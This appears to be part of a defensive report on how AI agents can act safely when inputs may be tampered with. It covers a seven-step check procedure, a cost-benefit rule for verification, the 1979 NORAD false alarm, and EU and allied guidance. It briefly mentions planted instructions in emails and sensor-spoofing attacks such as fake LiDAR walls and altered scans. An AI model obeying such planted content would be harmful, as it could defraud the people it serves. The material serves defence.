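An agent often has to decide before anyone can verify its input, but its designers can specify in advance what it may do in that situation.

None of the sources consulted sets out a complete procedure. The procedure below combines what exposed the tampering in the seven cases with official advice on agents. Most of that advice comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together.

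### Seven steps before acting

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices. An email from a known supplier contains an invoice for $500,000, new bank details and a request to pay today.

1. Record where the input came from and which checks it has passed. The email came from the supplier's usual address, but nobody has confirmed the new account. This record should stay attached to the bank details, because other software may later treat them as established. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a purchasing agent whose outputs other agents gradually come to trust without question.
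2. Treat the content as evidence and never as authority. The email is evidence that somebody wants the money in a new account. Permission to send it comes from the company's payment rules, which a sentence in an email can't change. Software outside the model has to enforce this, because the model may follow a planted instruction.
3. Work out what happens if the input is false. Here the company would lose $500,000 and probably never recover it. If the email had only given a new name for the supplier's contact person, a mistake would cost very little. The agent should do this before it judges how convincing the email is, since the altered CT scans convinced specialists.
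4. Look for evidence that the same attacker could not also have changed. A reply to the email would go to whoever controls the supplier's account, while a call to the number in the original contract would probably reach the real supplier. The official advice is to confirm critical details against several sources, but one source beyond the attacker's reach is worth more than five within it.
5. Choose a reversible step if there is one. The agent could schedule the payment for the next day and alert the finance department, which helps only if somebody reads the alert in time. A small test payment would risk little, but it would show only that the account exists, not who owns it.
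6. If the doubt remains and the action is hard to reverse, wait, use the safe fallback (the least harmful action available) or hand the decision to a person. Designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval. If the agent decided, an input that deceived it could also convince it that no approval was necessary.
7. Log the reason, together with the input and the results of the checks. The agent should not be able to edit the log. It should also save a copy of what it received, because a web page or a sensor reading may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

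A self-driving car at 60 km/h travels about 17 metres every second, so it has no time to check with a person before acting. Its designers have to work through these steps beforehand and build the answers into its software. For example, they might program the car to slow down whenever its camera detects a pedestrian and its LiDAR does not.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent that checked every input would be slow and expensive. Let p be the chance that the input is false, d the chance that a check reveals it, L the loss from acting on it and C the cost of checking. A check then prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so the agent should check when

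p × d × L > C

Suppose one input in 1,000 is false, and a phone call reveals 90% of the false ones and costs $200 in staff time and delay. Before an irreversible $500,000 payment, the call saves an average of 0.001 × 0.9 × $500,000, or $450, more than the call costs. Before a $2,000 payment, it saves only $1.80, so the agent should pay without calling.

| Loss if the input is false | Average saving from the call | Worth $200? | The call pays for itself if p is above |
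|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1.80 | No | 11% |
| $50,000 | $45 | No | 0.44% |
| $500,000 | $450 | Yes | 0.044% |
| $5 million | $4,500 | Yes | 0.0044% |

Companies rarely know p, so the last column is the most useful. A company can justify skipping the call before a $500,000 payment only if it is confident that fewer than one such input in 2,250 is false. For a $2,000 payment, it only has to believe that the share is below one in nine.

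Making an action easier to reverse can replace some of the checking, because it reduces the loss L. If the bank could recover 80% of a mistaken payment, the expected loss on $500,000 would fall to $100,000 and the average saving from the call to $90, so the call would no longer be worthwhile.

The simple rule leaves out the check's own false alarms. If a check wrongly flags a share f of true inputs, and each false alarm costs D, the agent should check only when

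p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × D

If f is 5%, the call before the $500,000 payment is still worthwhile as long as a false alarm costs less than about $5,000. A false alarm that stopped a factory for a day could easily cost more. The company might then do better with a more accurate check or a cheaper way to resolve alarms.

The same calculation shows when to stop checking. If a phone call that never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong, the chance that the input is false falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. A second, independent check of the same quality would save about $45 on average but cost $200. It would be worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeded about $2.2 million.

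### Attackers who know the rule

Attackers choose when to falsify an input, and they have more reason to do it when a lot of money depends on that input, so p rises with L. The rule instead assumes that p is fixed, like the chance of a mechanical fault.

For example, suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year and ten of the requests are false, an average of 0.1%. If the attackers aim only at the 100 largest payments, p is 10% for those and zero for the rest. For the smallest of the 100, say $20,000, a company using the average would estimate that a call saves $18 and skip it, but the real saving is $1,800. An agent should therefore use a higher p for valuable actions and for requests with features common in fraud, such as new bank details and a sudden deadline.

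Attackers can also exploit a fixed threshold by keeping each payment below it. With the numbers above, the agent calls only before payments of more than about $222,000, so three false invoices for $170,000 each would pass without a call and cost the company $510,000. To prevent this, the agent could add up the payments that depend on the same unverified bank details and apply the rule to the total. It could also check a random sample of payments below the threshold, so that attackers can't be sure any amount will go unchecked.

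The chance of detection, d, can also fall. An attacker who knows that the company always calls suppliers will first try to change the phone number in its records. An estimate of 90% based on past mistakes or clumsy frauds may be much too high for an attacker who has studied the check.

Losses can also add up across agents. If 1,000 agents each risk $2,000 on the same weather station, no single agent has reason to spend $200 on a check. Together they risk $2 million, so one shared check would save $1,800 on average.

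### The precedent of nuclear early warning

The United States has long compared independent evidence before treating a warning of a missile attack as real. In the system it used around 1980, satellites first detected the infrared light from a missile's burning motor, then radars on the ground tracked the missile by bouncing radio waves off it. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one, such as sunlight that a satellite registers as a rocket flame, is unlikely to affect the other. The military calls this dual phenomenology.

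Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly put a training tape simulating such an attack into a computer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The warning system sent the simulation out as if it were live data. An earlier account, the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system.

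When the warning centre contacted the radar sites, their radars were not detecting an attack. The screens in the three command centres matched only because they were showing the same false data. The radars provided separate evidence because their operators could report the readings without relying on the computer that held the tape.

This was an accident, which limits what it shows about tampering. Nobody was trying to deceive the radar operators or stop them from answering. An attacker who could put false data into the warning computer might also have tried to falsify the radar reports. Tensions between the two countries were also low, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reports some scepticism about the warning from the beginning, so the radar reports may not be the only reason the warning was rejected.

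Two lessons from the case do apply to agents. First, the second source should measure something physically different from the first, and its report should reach the agent by a different route. Second, every input should carry a record of its source. If the tape's data had been labeled as a simulation and the warning software had checked the label, the software could have stopped the false alarm before anyone needed to consult the radars.

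But an agent should not always wait for two sensors to agree. Suppose a car has two independent sensors, each of which detects 95% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 5% of clear scenes:

| The car brakes when | Real obstacles that make it brake | Clear scenes that make it brake |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 90.25% | 0.25% |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 99.75% | 9.75% |

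Requiring sensors to agree makes sense before launching missiles, because acting on a false warning would be catastrophic and irreversible. In a car, the same rule would let an attacker hide a pedestrian by deceiving only one sensor, as happened with Autoware's fusion software in the LiDAR experiments. A car should generally slow down if either sensor detects a person, and speed up again only when both show a clear road. This is safer, but the car will brake unnecessarily much more often.

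### What caution costs

Braking without reason can cause a collision from behind. Waiting can also be expensive for the company in the invoice example. Suppose it can't reach the supplier today, and that paying late would bring a penalty of $50,000. If B is the benefit of acting on time when the input is true, acting is better than waiting when

(1 − p) × B > p × L

With p at 0.1%, acting saves an average of $49,950 and loses an average of $500, so a strict ban on acting without verification would be a bad rule. But if one in five requests with new bank details and a same-day deadline were fraudulent, acting would save an average of $40,000 and lose an average of $100,000, so the agent should wait. The agent also has to take the penalty from the contract, not the email, because a fraudster could invent the penalty too.

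In medicine, waiting can harm the patients the check is meant to protect. The hypothetical hospital detector described earlier would raise about 5,000 false alarms a year and catch between nine and ten altered scans. If each alarm delayed treatment by two days, patients would wait more than 1,000 extra days in total for every altered scan the hospital caught. Some patients can safely wait two days, but a patient with a suspected stroke can't. For urgent cases, the hospital could start the treatment that both possible diagnoses require and take a second scan at the same time.

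Frequent alarms also wear down the people who have to respond. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance on industrial control from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary shutdowns or accidents, distract operators and lead them to make further mistakes. After the false missile warning in 1979, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained that such alerts were not rare and that officials had grown complacent about them.

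Attackers can also trigger the fallback on purpose. In the LiDAR experiments, the test vehicle followed its own safety rules when it stopped for a fake wall, but a criminal could stop a delivery van the same way. If a suspicious temperature reading cancelled a weather bet and returned the stakes, a gambler about to lose could warm the thermometer just enough to raise suspicion and get the money back.

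Designers can give attackers less reason to trigger a fallback deliberately. A weather bet could stay open until it can be settled with readings from other stations, so that nobody gains from making the first reading suspicious. A vehicle could creep forward or take another route when its other sensors show a clear road, and an industrial system could return to ordinary automatic control. CISA recommends fallbacks that don't disrupt critical operations, and thresholds for switching from AI back to conventional systems. An attacker who can force the switch will still cause some disruption, so the older system has to be able to run the plant for a while.

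None of the sources consulted measures how often precautions against tampering cause needless braking or delayed treatment, or how often attackers deliberately trigger fallbacks. An organisation could estimate the first two by running its precautionary rule on past data and counting how often it would have intervened.

### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many organisations would probably have a person decide when an agent can't verify its input. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that agents never take high-impact actions without a person's approval. This makes somebody responsible for the decision, but that person may not notice a false input.

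The value of human review also depends on d, the share of tampering it detects. The radiologists in the Ben-Gurion trial missed 87% of removed tumours even after a warning, so d was about 13%, though this estimate comes from only 15 readings. With the earlier values for p, L and C, this check would save $65 and cost $200. The radiologists were skilled, but they had only the altered image to examine.

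People are a better check when the tampering deceives only the machine, as with the laser and the planted text. They can also help when they have other evidence. For example, a finance clerk who phones the supplier contributes more than one who studies the invoice, and a radiologist can order a second scan.

An agent that hands a decision to a reviewer should send the suspicious file along with an explanation of where it came from, which checks the agent could not complete, what depends on the answer and how to get independent evidence. CISA suggests training industrial staff to check an AI system's output against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, or against their own senses. It also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it.

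Reviewers also need time. The warned radiologists took about ten minutes per scan, which would allow 48 scans in an eight-hour day without a break. If an agent asked one person for 300 approvals in that day, the reviewer would have about a minute and a half for each. The checking rule can reduce the number of requests by reserving review for actions that could cause large, irreversible losses.

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can review them. If a remote operator needed five seconds to understand a scene, a car at 60 km/h would travel 83 metres in that time. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly controls industrial equipment, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. In these systems, people have to set the limits in advance, and the machine has to apply the fallback itself.

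### What EU law requires

The main legal duty in the official texts considered here comes from Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. The article applies only to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, and must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities.

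This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI used in critical infrastructure, law enforcement and credit assessment. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to an online edition of *Article 15*. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Act will not apply directly to machinery, and that the Commission can instead add requirements for AI under the EU's machinery law.

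Under Article 15, developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but they don't have to provide a fallback in every case. The article has no equivalent of the checking rule and doesn't specify when a system must stop or ask a person. Developers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but accuracy measured on authentic inputs would be a poor guide to performance on altered ones.

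It is also unclear how well the article covers the kinds of tampering in the seven cases. It lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. A planted tumour fits this description as poorly as it fits NIST's definition of evasion, and for the same reason. The broader duty to resist outsiders probably covers an intruder who changes scans on an unprotected network. A person who warms the air around a thermometer exploits no flaw in the software, so the duty to cope with inconsistencies in the surroundings may fit that case better. Regulators or courts may read the text differently.

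According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), unwanted changes in a model's output can have hostile or accidental causes in machine-learning research. Article 15 of the Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. A system that receives a strange temperature reading can't always tell whether the cause is a fault or an attack, so a sensible fallback has to work for both.

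### What official guidance advises

The American and allied guidance is not legally binding, and CISA's document on industrial control states that everything in it is voluntary. Even so, it says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. It also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms they expect from an AI system with the number of real events, which is the base-rate calculation applied to an industrial plant.

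*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is mostly about training data. It recommends recording where data came from, using cryptographic fingerprints to detect changes, and signing both the original data and every revision. These measures would also protect a scan or document on its way to a trained model. According to the guidance, though, a signed history doesn't show whether the content is true.

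Two of its suggestions need care when an agent applies them to live inputs. The NSA says sudden, large changes in a model's inputs or outputs are more likely to come from an attack, and slow ones from natural drift. The spike in Paris would have looked suspicious by this standard, but a false navigation signal that gradually moved a ship off course would not. For training data collected from the web, the guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many sites. An agent that used this test on breaking news could have accepted the false Bahrain picture because so many people had shared it.

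The Australian-led guidance of 2026 comes closest to the seven steps. It advises agents to consider how far they can trust each data source, and organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let an agent make the $500,000 payment on its own, however many checks the invoice had passed.

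The guidance doesn't explain how to decide whether a check is worth doing, or what to do when every available source could be false. Newer advice doesn't answer these questions either. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers agents that exceed their instructions, and its definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed.
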